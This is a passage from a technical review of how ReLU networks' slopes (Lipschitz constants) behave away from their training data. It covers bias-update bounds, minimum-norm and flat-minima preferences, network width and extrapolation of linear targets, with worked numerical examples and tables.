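The first layer computes W₁x + b₁, and the rest of the network depends on x only through this sum. A small change in the bias b₁ therefore affects the output exactly as the same change in W₁x would. Write q(x) for the gradient of the output with respect to b₁. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ q(x)

In the version of gradient descent that Loukas and colleagues analyse, each step uses one randomly chosen training example. The length of the resulting bias update is α|e|·‖q(x)‖, where α is the learning rate and e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For squared error, e is just the prediction error. Dividing the length of the update by α|e| leaves ‖q(x)‖, the normalised update. If β is the largest singular value of W₁, then

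‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ β × normalised update

The three-unit network from the first section outputs 0.5 at x = 1.5. If a training example there has target 0, then e = 0.5. The first two units are on, so q = (1, −2, 0), with length 2.24. With α = 0.01, the bias moves by 0.01 × 0.5 × 2.24 = 0.0112. Dividing by αe = 0.005 gives 2.24 again, and multiplying by β = √3 gives an upper limit of 3.9 on the size of the slope there, which is actually 1.

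The first theorem in the paper adds up these inequalities over training. The steeper the network is at its training examples, the longer the path its first-layer bias must travel, once each step has been normalised. The theorem also uses the smallest singular value of W₁ to give a lower limit on the slope, but this limit is valid only if the first layer has no more units than the network has inputs. In the example, W₁ has a single singular value, √3, so the lower limit would be 3.9. This is too high because the contributions 1 and −2 partly cancel in passing through W₁ but not in the length of the bias update. The bounds on empty regions use only the upper limit, so this error doesn't affect them.

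Loukas and colleagues call a network a *steady learner* if, from some step onwards, every normalised update is at most a fixed number φ. The slope at every training example is then very probably at most βφ, which is 3 if β = 1.5 and φ = 2. The bound isn't certain because each step tests only one example, so some may go untested. With 100 training examples, the chance that a particular one goes untested for 1,000 steps is 0.99^1000, about 0.00004.

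Depth doesn't appear in this bound, whereas the product bound for ten layers of norm 1.5 is about 58. But φ can grow with depth, since q(x) depends on all the later layers.

The normalised update at a training example x equals ‖q(x)‖ at the current weights, so anyone with the network can compute it directly. The history of the bias is a convenient way to read off this number during training, but it adds no information about the final network beyond what its weights already determine.

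### Building an empty region from occupied ones

The second theorem extends the bound to regions without data by describing the network in terms of its pathways. A pathway consists of one unit from each hidden layer and is open at an input if all of those units are on. The input gradient is a sum over the open pathways, each contributing the product of the weights along it.

The activation vector s(x) has one entry for each pathway, equal to 1 if the pathway is open and 0 if it is closed. Each entry is the product of one number from each layer's pattern. For example, if two hidden layers have patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1), then s(x) is (1, 1, 0, 0), so the two pathways through the first unit of the first layer are open and the other two are closed.

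For fixed weights, the gradient is a linear function of s(x). So if the activation vector at a new input x is a combination of those at training examples, the gradient is the same combination of their gradients:

s(x) = Σ aₖ s(xₖ) implies ∇f(x) = Σ aₖ ∇f(xₖ)

The slope at x is then at most Σ |aₖ|·‖∇f(xₖ)‖. A network with one input and two units is enough to see this:

f(x) = 2·max(0, 1 − x) + 3·max(0, x + 1)

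Below −1, only the first unit is on, and the slope is −2. Between −1 and 1, both are on, and the slope is 1. Above 1, only the second is on, and the slope is 3. The slopes in any two of these regions determine the slope in the third.

| Training inputs | Empty region | Its activation vector | Exact slope | Upper limit on its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | −1 to 1 | (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) | −2 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
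| 0 and 2 | below −1 | (1, 0) = (1, 1) − (0, 1) | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| −2 and 0 | above 1 | (0, 1) = (1, 1) − (1, 0) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

Computing the exact slope requires the full gradients at the training examples. The bias updates only bound the gradients' lengths, so Loukas and colleagues have to add up these bounds, which ignores any cancellation between the gradients.

Their theorem covers networks whose weights are still changing, but it assumes that after some step in training, the activation pattern at each training example stays the same and the slope there varies by a factor of at most 1 + γ. Loukas and colleagues note that one can always meet this condition by lowering the learning rate fast enough, though that partly amounts to stopping training. It is unclear how soon the condition would hold otherwise. Humayun and colleagues found that region boundaries near the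 training images were still moving long after the network had fitted those images.

Under this assumption, the slope in the region around x is at most

(1 + γ) β ξ × min Σ |aₖ| φₖ, subject to s(x) = Σ aₖ s(xₖ)

Here φₖ is the normalised update for example xₖ, and the minimum is over all combinations that give the right activation vector. The factor ξ is 1 for regression.

In the simplest case, s(x) is the plain sum of the vectors at k training examples, and the bound is k·β(1 + γ)·φ, where φ is the largest normalised update. With k = 3, β = 1.5, γ = 0.1 and φ = 2, the bound is 3 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 2 = 9.9. The slope at the training examples is at most 3, so the empty region could be about three times as steep.

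For a classifier whose output passes through a sigmoid, ξ = 0.25/(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the training output closest to 0 or 1. If the most confident output is 0.9, ξ is 2.8; at 0.99 it is 25, and at 0.999 it is 250. This factor accounts for the flattening of the sigmoid at confident outputs, which also complicated the measurements on MNIST.

### Regions that no combination reaches

If a unit is off at every training example, the entry for each pathway through it is zero in every training vector. No combination of these vectors can make that entry 1, so the theorem gives no bound at inputs where the unit switches on and opens a pathway. Its conditions therefore exclude the inactive unit with slope M from the previous section.

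Units that are each on at some examples can cause the same difficulty if they are never on together. The training vectors can reach every conceivable activation vector only if they vary in as many independent directions as there are pathways, which takes at least as many examples as the product of the layer widths. One hidden layer of 100 units needs at least 100 examples, two such layers need at least 10,000, and three need at least a million. For the 20-layer network of width 200 that Novak and colleagues trained on MNIST, the minimum is about 10⁴⁶.

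These counts are for covering every vector, including many that no input produces. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) found that the number of patterns in a typical ReLU network is far below the theoretical maximum, both before and during training. So fewer examples might be enough to cover the patterns that do occur. But even a network with few patterns can have one, far from the data, that opens a pathway closed at every training example.

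### What Dropout adds

Dropout randomly switches off units at each training step. Loukas and colleagues use it to get several activation patterns from each example. In the two-unit network, suppose the only training example is at 0, where both units are on. Without Dropout, the training updates carry information only about the slope at 0, which is 1. With Dropout, this single example is enough to bound the slope everywhere, because some steps have only the first unit on and others only the second. The updates then also carry information about the slopes −2 and 3, which the full network has below −1 and above 1.

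The third theorem is an attempt to generalize this. It covers two-class classifiers in which each active unit is switched off with probability ½. (For networks with more than two layers, the analysis assumes that units are switched off at the end of the forward pass, not during it as in standard Dropout.) The strongest condition is that every pathway open at any input in the domain must be open at some training example. One training example with all units on would satisfy it. The network must also be a steady learner with settled patterns, and its training outputs must stay between μ and 1 − μ.

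For large networks, the resulting limit on the slope over the whole domain is about

(1 + γ) β φ log(n) / (4 μ(1 − μ) p)

where n is the number of hidden units and p is the share of training examples at which the least active unit is on. Loukas and colleagues state that this exceeds the true Lipschitz constant by at most a factor of order log(n). For three layers of 100 units, log(300) is only 5.7. But the remaining factors can be large. With the earlier values of β, γ and φ, and with μ and p both equal to 0.1, the limit is about 520, compared with 3 at the training examples.

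The logarithm comes from the number of examples needed to turn every unit on at least once. If a unit is on for a share p of the examples, the probability that it is off for all of k random examples is at most e^(−kp), so roughly log(n)/p examples should be enough. The next step of the proof is the claim that Dropout can cut these examples' patterns down to pieces that add up to the pattern at any new input.

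This proof contains two errors. The first is assuming that if every unit is on at some example, every pathway is open at some example. In a network with two hidden layers of two units each, one example might turn on the first unit in both layers and another the second unit in both. Every unit is then on at some example, but the pathway from the first unit of one layer to the second unit of the next is closed at both examples. An input that turns on all four units opens four pathways, and combining pieces of the two examples' patterns gives only two of them. Algebraically, the proof replaces a sum of products with a product of sums, which is valid only for a single hidden layer.

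The second error is in the estimate of how long training must last. The proof uses the probability of success where it needs the probability of failure, and so concludes that a fairly short training run is enough. Suppose ten examples are needed and each has 50 active units. The chance that Dropout produces one particular set of pieces is 2^(−500), or about 10^(−151). Many different sets would work, but far too few to offset such a small probability. The logarithmic factor is therefore unproved for networks with more than one hidden layer. For one hidden layer, the argument requires vastly more steps than the theorem allows. Neither error affects the earlier theorem on empty regions.

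Loukas and colleagues use the logarithmic factor to bound test error. If a classifier's output is well away from ½ at a training example and its slope is limited, its answer can't change within some radius r of that example. They then count the balls of radius r needed to cover the data. For data on a k-dimensional surface, that number grows as (1/r)^k, and the training set must be larger than that number. With the numbers above, r is at most 0.0004, so even a two-dimensional surface of ordinary size would need millions of examples. The argument assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

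### What the experiments tested

Most of the experiments concern slopes at the training examples. Loukas and colleagues trained five-layer ReLU networks on a two-dimensional wave placed inside a ten-dimensional input space, using 100 training points and four frequencies. They also trained small convolutional networks to tell dogs from airplanes in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, after randomly corrupting 0, 20, 40 or 60% of the labels. Higher frequencies and more corrupted labels both require a steeper function.

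In both experiments, the normalised path of the first-layer bias was longer for harder tasks, and longer paths were associated with higher test loss. The biases also varied more over the last ten epochs (passes through the training data). In the wave experiment, they ended farther from their starting values when the frequency was higher. The image classifiers did not follow that pattern. This fits the theory, because the derivative of their loss can grow without limit when the network is confidently wrong.

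In these networks, the first layer's weights W₁ were fixed to the identity matrix, so the input gradient is the bias gradient. The normalised update therefore exactly equals the slope when each step uses one example, and the experiments didn't really test the link between the two. They did show that networks fitted to harder tasks were steeper at their training examples, and that this steepness went with worse test performance.

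In another run on the wave, Loukas and colleagues let the first-layer weights train freely and tracked the biases of every layer. The bias paths in the first three layers still got longer as the frequency increased, but those in the last two did not. Larger batches of 16 or 32 examples gave the same ordering of tasks. Loukas and colleagues also trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one to distinguish handwritten 3s from 6s. With 100 images per class, the two fitted the training set equally well, but the convolutional network had the shorter bias path and overfitted less.

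Loukas and colleagues tested the bound on empty regions in only one experiment, reported in an appendix, using a network with two hidden layers and 200 training points on the wave. They computed the true slope in each linear region and compared it with the theorem's bound. Where the theorem applied, the bound was about four times the true slope, which is very tight compared with most product bounds. But the theorem gave no bound in some of the empty regions, and they concluded that the theory does not explain the network's global behaviour. They tested only one small network, so the factor of four may not hold for larger ones.

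### Gaps between examples, or inputs beyond them

Loukas and colleagues' definition of an empty region doesn't involve distance, so an empty region can lie very close to a training example, even though they describe these regions as "far from any training point". They note that small empty regions are likely to lie close to occupied ones, and they need to bound the slope in these empty regions because test examples will fall there. In the appendix experiment, they drew the training points evenly from a square, so the empty regions among those points are gaps in the data. The bound on test error also concerns gaps, since it covers only inputs from the training distribution.

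The theorem can apply to extrapolation. In the two-unit network, examples at 0 and 2 bound the slope at every input below −1, even minus a million, because the region extends indefinitely and the slope is the same throughout. With one hidden layer, as many examples as units can be enough to bound the slope over the entire input space, provided that their activation patterns are sufficiently different. Whether the theorem covers an input depends on whether the input activates pathways familiar from training, which a distant input may do when a nearby one does not.

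The experiments don't show whether deep networks meet the condition beyond their data. Moving away from the data in a new direction switches many units on or off, possibly into combinations that never occurred in training. The result therefore seems best read as a bound that covers some of the gaps in the data and occasionally extends beyond the edge of the data.

The theorem is also of limited use for checking a particular input, because applying it requires finding the activation pattern at that input, and computing the exact slope from that pattern takes little more work. Its value is in showing that slopes in different regions are related because they are built from the same pathways.

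### Other routes from training to the slope

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, found a similar link through the first-layer weights instead of the biases. They extend it to inputs near a training example x₀ with a simple substitution. Since the first layer multiplies weights by inputs, moving the input from x₀ to x has the same effect as leaving it at x₀ and changing W₁ slightly. The required change in W₁ has a norm of at most

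‖W₁‖ · ‖x − x₀‖ / ‖x₀‖

If the network's gradient with respect to its weights doesn't grow too much under weight changes of this size, the slope at x is bounded too. For example, if this holds for weight changes of up to 0.1, and ‖W₁‖ = 2 and ‖x₀‖ = 10, the bound covers inputs up to 0.5 away from x₀. Unlike the pathway condition, this condition limits distance, so the result applies only near the training data. Their bound on test error therefore assumes that most test inputs lie close to a training example.

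In 2023, Gamba and colleagues extended the link from the first layer to the weights of later layers, but their inequality still concerns only the average slope over the training examples. They hypothesize that wide networks may be smooth on all inputs because they fit their data quickly and end up relatively close to their starting weights. In their experiments, the weights of most layers moved farthest at about the width where, as described earlier, the slopes on random noise peaked. This correlation across widths doesn't limit the slope of any particular network.

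More recent work tends to control the Lipschitz constant during training or to restrict the kind of training. *Step by Step* (2025) proves that a suitably decaying learning rate guarantees a chosen Lipschitz constant for two-layer networks. Starting with a constant rate and switching to the decay later also brings the network close to a point where the loss stops improving. *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* proves upper limits on the local Lipschitz constant that don't grow with the width of the network. These limits apply to deep networks with smooth units, both at their random starting weights and throughout lazy training, in which the weights barely move. Neither approach requires a new input's activation pattern to be a combination of patterns at the training examples.

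No published work appears to extend the theorem on empty regions or to test it on a large network.

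## Which functions training prefers, and how far that preference reaches beyond the data

Training favors some of the functions that fit its data over others. If it reliably favors functions with small slopes, that preference could supply the assumption needed for extrapolation, which the data alone cannot. Researchers have tried to explain the preference by small weights, large training steps and network size. Small weights give the limit that reaches furthest beyond the data, because they restrict the slope at every input, but the sharpest result holds only for networks with one input and one hidden layer.

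### Small weights and the total change of slope

In a network with one input, a ReLU unit u·max(0, wx + b) changes slope by |uw| at its kink. Doubling w and b while halving u leaves the function the same, so many choices of weights give the same unit. Among these choices, the penalty ½(u² + w²) is smallest when u and w are equal in size, and it then equals |uw|. For example, a slope change of 4 has a penalty of 4 if u and w are both 2, but 8.5 if u = 1 and w = 4.

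The cheapest way to build a function therefore costs about as much as the total amount by which its slope changes. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer of any width and no penalty on the biases. Their exact formula is

cost(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total change of slope, and f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the final slopes on the left and right. The second term matters for functions that are nearly straight. The function f(x) = x has no kink, but a ReLU network needs two units to produce it, max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and each unit adds 1 to the formula's value.

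Under this measure, a unit adds to the total even if it is off at every training example. The total for the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + M·max(0, x − 2) is 2 + M when M is positive, so a preference for small weights pushes M to zero.

### Fitting four points

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes the exact fits with the smallest penalty when the network also has an unpenalized linear term ax + b. The penalty is then the total change of slope. Suppose the training examples are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The lines between neighbouring examples have slopes 0, 1 and 2, and each function in the table fits all four points exactly.

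| Fit | Slopes from left to right | Total change of slope | Steepest slope | Output at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines between the examples | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| One kink at x = 1.5 | 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| A dip between x = 1 and x = 2 | 0, −1, 3, 2 | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| Straight lines, with an extra kink at x = 4 | 0, 1, 2, 7 | 7 | 7 | 47 |

Any exact fit must have average slopes of 0, 1 and 2 on the three intervals, so its total change of slope is at least 2. The first two fits reach this minimum. The dip and the extra kink each increase this total, although neither affects the training error.

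Hanin proves that every minimum-norm fit follows the straight lines through the two leftmost and the two rightmost data points, and continues them indefinitely beyond the data. In the example, the fits can differ only between x = 1 and x = 2. The data bend upwards at both of these points, so the fit may curve below the straight line between them. If the data bent upwards at one point and downwards at the next, the fit would have to be straight in between.

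It follows that no minimum-norm fit is steeper anywhere, even beyond the data, than the steepest line between two neighbouring examples. That slope is the Lipschitz constant of the data, so these networks have the same Lipschitz constant as the McShane and Whitney extensions. If the target has Lipschitz constant L and the m examples are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the error within that interval is at most about 2L/m. Beyond the last example, the error can still grow with distance.

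The free linear term affects the outer slopes. Adding 2x to the four targets gives 0, 2, 5 and 9, with slopes 2, 3 and 4. With the free term, the network continues at slope 4 and outputs 37 at x = 10. Without it, flattening the function outside the data lowers the penalty given by the formula of Savarese and colleagues. The two outer slopes then only have to add up to 4, with the right-hand one between 2 and 4. The output at x = 10 can therefore be anything from 23 to 37, even though none of these fits is steeper than the data.

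The remaining premise is that training finds a minimum-norm fit. Hanin calls this plausible for gradient descent with a weight decay that fades to zero, but does not prove it. He also notes that earlier work on gradient descent with randomly perturbed labels arrives at the same set of functions under some assumptions. Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 units on ten points with a very small weight penalty. Both reached the minimum cost, 4.35, with visibly different functions. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one small dataset.

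### Small weights with several inputs

A kink is a single point when a network has one input, but with several inputs it is a hyperplane, a flat boundary that runs through the whole space. The network can therefore build a local bump only if its kinks cancel everywhere else. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) derives a formula for the smallest weight norm needed to represent a function of any number of inputs. The formula uses the Radon transform, which records a function's integral over every hyperplane.

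They found that the minimum weight penalty for a smooth bump of fixed height and radius ε is proportional to 1/ε, as is the bump's slope. Training that penalises large weights therefore discourages the bumps that McCormick's proof adds outside the data. The penalty is infinite for a general piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region, so no network with one hidden layer can approach such a function with bounded weights, however wide the network is.

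The cost also limits the slope directly. If we rescale each unit so that its incoming weight vector wₖ has length 1, and call its output weight aₖ, then the gradient at any input is the sum of aₖwₖ over the active units. Its norm is therefore at most Σ|aₖ|, which is the cost. This limit holds at every input, however far from the data.

However, the limit on the slope can be far above the data's own Lipschitz constant. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks* considers n random points on a sphere, each with a random label of 1 or −1. For a bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer that fits such data, the limit is typically at least √n. That is 100 for 10,000 points, even though some function with a constant of at most 2 fits the same data. Hanin's sharper conclusion requires ordering the examples along a line, which is impossible with several inputs.

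Minimizing the weight norm would also remove the leftover slopes in directions in which the data never vary. If all the data lie in a subspace through the origin, deleting the part of each first-layer weight vector perpendicular to that subspace reduces the norm without changing any training prediction. Plain gradient descent leaves these perpendicular parts at their initial values, so it doesn't generally reach the minimum norm.

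The preference also depends on the type of network and training. Ongie and colleagues give a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers can represent with small weights, but that no network with one hidden layer can represent with a finite weight norm. They also show that no kernel method has the same preference, so these results don't describe the kernel regime, in which Xu and colleagues proved that predictions become nearly linear far from the data.

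### Large steps and flat minima

Gradient descent can favour gentle functions even without a penalty on the weights. Suppose the training loss near a minimum has curvature λ in some direction, meaning its slope changes at rate λ as the weights move in that direction. Each step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 5, the distance halves at every step. With λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots and lands farther away than it started. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the largest curvature is at most 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

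Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, turned this into a condition on the function itself. For a network with one input and one hidden layer that fits its data exactly under squared error, with no kink exactly at an example, they proved that

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2

The left-hand side is again a total change of slope, but it multiplies each change by a weight g(x) that depends only on the training inputs. If X is a training input chosen at random, g(x) is the smaller of

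P(X > x)² · E[X − x | X > x] · √(1 + E[X | X > x]²)

and the corresponding expression for the examples to the left of x. Outside the range of the data, g(x) is zero. A unit that switches on at x can affect the loss only through the examples at which it is on. If there are few of them, the unit adds little curvature even when its weights are large.

The table gives the largest slope change that the condition allows at a single kink, calculated from the formula for many examples spread evenly between −1 and 1.

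| Position of the kink | Weight g(x) | Largest change, η = 1 | Largest change, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.6 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 26 | 490 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 2,900 | 55,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.00000018 | 2.8 million | 54 million |
| Beyond 1 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

The limit is useful in the middle of the data, very weak near the edge and absent beyond it. For example, the inactive unit M·max(0, x − 2) satisfies the condition for any M.

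In a gap inside the data, by contrast, the weight can be large. If half the examples lie close to −1 and the other half close to 1, the weight at 0 is about 0.35, more than twice its value for evenly spread data. A unit that switches on in the middle of the gap is still on at half the examples, so giving it large weights would make the loss sharply curved. In one dimension, the amount of data on each side of the kink matters much more than the distance to the nearest example.

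Mulayoff and colleagues also demonstrated the effect of step size by training two identical networks from the same starting weights and tripling the step size of one when it neared a minimum. Its loss jumped, and it settled at a different minimum with a smoother function. In practice, training often reduces the step size towards the end, which weakens the guarantee. Going from η = 0.1 to η = 0.001 raises the right-hand side of the condition from 9.5 to 999.5, although the weights may stay near the flatter minimum reached with the larger steps.

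### Why the edge matters more in high dimensions

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues extended the condition to networks with several inputs in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023). The weight of a kink then depends on the direction and position of its boundary. It is positive if training examples lie on both sides of the boundary and zero if they all lie on one side.

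The argument therefore applies only inside the convex hull of the training inputs. For any point outside the hull, some boundary separates that point from every training example, and a unit that switches on across that boundary can be arbitrarily steep. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull, so the stability condition alone can't limit the slope at any of them.

Large steps also tend to move kinks away from the centre of the data and towards the edge, where the condition restricts them least. Nacson and colleagues derived this for data spread equally in all directions, such as Gaussian data. The function becomes flatter in the middle but keeps some kinks near the edge.

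In high dimensions, most of the data can be near the edge. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For a boundary at distance t from the centre, the weight falls roughly as

(1 − t)^(d+2)

Halfway to the surface, this factor is 1/8 in one dimension and 1/4,096 in ten. The outermost tenth of the radius contains 10% of the data in one dimension and 65% in ten. A unit can also cut off a small cap of the ball containing only a few examples in exponentially many directions. A network can therefore satisfy the condition with steep units that each activate on very few examples. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

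They demonstrated it with 2,048 hidden units and 512 examples of a ten-dimensional linear function, adding noise of variance 1 to the targets. With step size η = 0.9 and no weight decay, the curvature hovered around 2/η ≈ 2.2, as the theory predicts. Each unit was active on at most 10% of the examples, but its weights remained large. With η = 0.01 and weight decay, all units stayed active and their weights stayed small. The mean squared error was 1.105 in the first run and 0.055 in the second. These errors were probably measured against the noiseless function, since a network that memorises noise of variance 1 would have a mean squared error of about 1 against it. The two runs differed in both step size and weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

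Liang and colleagues also compared how much data networks need to generalize under each preference. For flat minima, they proved that no general guarantee on the gap between training and test error can shrink faster than about n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples and d is the input dimension. Halving the guaranteed gap then takes at least 45 times as much data in ten dimensions and 47 million times as much in fifty. For networks with small weights, known guarantees shrink as about n^(−1/4), so 16 times as much data is enough in any dimension.

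Liang and colleagues take their test points from the same ball as the training data, so even the region near the ball's surface is inside the support. They describe their results as covering extrapolation because the results include this region. The weight is zero for boundaries that miss the ball entirely.

### Flat minima in deep networks

All of these stability results concern networks with one hidden layer. In experiments on deep networks, the curvature typically rises during training and then hovers around 2/η. MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, propose that this curvature controls the largest Jacobian norm at the training examples. They present the link as a working assumption with known exceptions, which arise partly because the first layer's weights contribute to the Jacobian but not to the main formula for the curvature.

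MacDonald and colleagues then extend the limit from the examples to the rest of the support. With high probability, the Lipschitz constant over the support is at most the largest value, over the training examples, of

(Jacobian norm at the example) + (variation of the Jacobian within a distance δ of it)

The distance δ shrinks as the number of examples grows, but very slowly in high dimensions. For data spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the formula gives δ ≈ 1.6 for 60,000 examples, at 95% confidence. That is about half the cube's diagonal, so the second term can depend on slopes far from the example. The theorem covers gaps between examples in principle, but in this case most of the difficulty lies in a term that can't be determined from the training examples, and the theorem gives no limit outside the support of the data distribution.

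### Wider networks are often gentler

Network size also affects which function training finds. As a network gets wider, test error often falls, rises to a peak near the width at which the network can just fit its training set, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. At the peak, the network can fit the data, including any wrong labels, in only a few ways. A wider network can fit them in many ways, and the smallest weight norm that does so cannot rise as units are added, because the extra units' weights can be set to zero.

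Sensitivity follows the same curve. Khromov and Singh found double descent with width in both the sampled lower bound and the product bound. Gamba and colleagues found it in sensitivity measured at the training images, both in vision transformers and in the convolutional networks and ResNets described earlier. They trained their networks without weight decay, so an explicit penalty on large weights can't explain the second fall. In their convolutional networks and ResNets, the average curvature of the loss peaked near the width where sensitivity peaked, which fits the idea that networks at flat minima compute less sensitive functions.

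The evidence is weaker for inputs far from the training data. The product bound applies to every input, and Gamba and colleagues found that it also peaks near the width at which the network just fits the data. But for deep networks this bound can be so loose that it could fall by a large factor while the true constant stayed the same. Their measurements on random noise, described earlier, are better evidence that the outputs of wide networks also change more slowly far from real images, though noise is only one kind of unfamiliar input.

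### Small networks have to be steep

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a theoretical reason for part of this pattern in 2021. Consider n examples with noisy labels in d dimensions and a model with p parameters of reasonable size. If the model fits the examples more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a distribution with strong concentration properties, such as a Gaussian. For 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, the expression is 10 with 470,000 parameters and 1 with 47 million. The unknown constant makes the individual numbers uninformative, but the ratio shows that a hundred times as many parameters lowers the limit tenfold.

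This is a lower limit, so it shows that a small network must be steep but not whether a large one is gentle. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks* contains an earlier conjecture of the same form, that a network with one hidden layer of k units that fits n random points on a sphere has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k) on that sphere. In an experiment with trained networks that had one unit per example, the largest gradient at randomly chosen points stayed roughly constant as d grew. With only 10n/d units, it rose roughly in proportion to √d.

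The same work shows that a wide network can be gentle by writing one down:

f(x) = Σ 10yᵢ·max(0, xᵢ·x − 0.9)

On the unit sphere, each unit is on only near its own example, so the slope there is at most 10. Away from the sphere, the units overlap, and far enough out in a typical direction, about half of them are on. The gradient there is a sum of about n/2 vectors of length 10 with random signs, so its norm is about 10√(n/2), or roughly 700 for 10,000 examples. This network is about 70 times as steep far from the data as it needs to be on the sphere. Training might not find this function, but the example shows that size alone doesn't limit the slope beyond the data.

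### When the weights barely move

How far the weights move during training can limit the function beyond the data. Suppose three layers each start with a largest singular value of 2, and training changes each by a matrix whose largest singular value is at most 0.5. The product bound after training is then at most 2.5³ ≈ 15.6, and it holds for every input. This is why Gamba and colleagues treat distance from the starting weights as a limit on the function even away from the training examples.

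Before *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* (Evangelidis and Krahmer), theoretical upper bounds grew logarithmically with width and applied only to ReLU networks at their random starting weights. The new bounds are on the local Lipschitz constant, so they cover a limited region of inputs and not points arbitrarily far from the data. At the start of training, such a bound can cover a region without training data as well as one with it, because the network has not yet used any examples.

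The corresponding result for trained ReLU networks is still missing. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) covers random weights and leaves trained ones to future work.

Real training can also move a network far from its starting point, even a very wide one. Khromov and Singh compared the sensitivity of fully connected ReLU networks before and after training on MNIST1D.

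| Width of the hidden layer | Growth of the sampled lower bound | Growth of the product bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

The wider network changed less, as expected from the theory of lazy training, but it still became 40 times as steep at its steepest training example. A bound that requires the weights to stay near their starting values therefore doesn't apply to networks trained this way.

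## From slope to prediction: linear growth, false confidence and retreat to a constant

A network's Lipschitz constant limits how quickly its predictions can change, but it doesn't determine whether they are right. Researchers have seen some networks follow the true function far from the training data, while others become almost certain of a meaningless answer or give nearly the same answer to every unfamiliar input. All three behaviors can occur when the constant is modest.

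### A modest slope still allows large errors

If a network f and its target g have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g, the error at a new input is at most the error at a training example plus (L_f + L_g) times the distance between the two inputs. Even when both constants are 1, this bound allows an error of about 200 at distance 100.

Errors can grow this fast. Suppose the data end at x = 1, and the network and the target are both 0 up to that point. Beyond it, the network rises with slope 1 and the target falls with slope −1. The training error is zero, but the error at x = 11 is 20.

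The limit is too pessimistic when the two functions rise and fall together. A sharper version uses the Lipschitz constant L_e of the error itself, e = f − g:

|e(x)| ≤ |e(x₀)| + |e(x) − e(x₀)| ≤ |e(x₀)| + L_e‖x − x₀‖

L_e is never more than L_f + L_g and can be far less. If f(x) = 1000x + 0.1 and g(x) = 1000x, both functions are steep, but L_e is zero and the error is 0.1 at every distance.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) use this version in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* to decide where a robot can rely on a learned model of its own movements. In their one-dimensional illustration, a straight line approximates a curved function between −1 and 2. The largest training error is 0.116, every point in the interval is within 0.363 of a training example, and L_e is 0.192. The error in the interval is therefore at most 0.116 + 0.192 × 0.363 = 0.186.

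A more distant training example can give a smaller limit than the nearest one. With L_e = 0.2, an example at distance 1 with error 0.5 gives a limit of 0.7, while one at distance 2 with error 0.05 gives 0.45. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) therefore takes the smallest limit over all training examples.

L_e depends on the target, so it can't be determined from the network's weights alone. Knuth and colleagues estimate it by sampling the real system inside the region where they plan to use the model, and they warn that it can be larger outside that region.

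### When the straight continuation is correct

A ReLU network extrapolates perfectly if its final slopes match those of the target, however steep they are. Xu and colleagues found conditions under which training produces this match for a linear target, β·x, and a ReLU network with two layers of weights in the kernel regime. The network approaches the target everywhere as the number of examples grows if the training distribution covers one connected region that includes every direction from the origin. With two inputs, a square centred on the origin meets this condition, but a square that contains only positive values does not.

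A single unit on each side of zero is enough to see why direction matters:

f(x) = a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x)

If the target is 3x and all the training inputs are positive, training sets a to 3 but leaves b at its random starting value, as with the inactive units described earlier. At x = −10 the network outputs 10b instead of −30.

Xu and colleagues prove that 2d well-chosen examples are enough in d dimensions: one in each of d perpendicular directions and one in each opposite direction. A linear model would need only d, since its slope is the same on both sides of the origin.

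Their experiments with ordinary networks agree with the theory. Errors on linear targets were small when the training data covered all directions, and much larger when some inputs were always negative or one input never changed. Errors also depended on the shape of the target function.

| Target | Behaviour along a ray at distance t | Extrapolation by ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | proportional to t | correct if the data cover all directions |
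| Sum of absolute values | proportional to t | correct with suitable training settings |
| Quadratic function | grows as t² | fails |
| Sum of square roots | grows as √t | fails |
| Sum of cosines | oscillates | fails |

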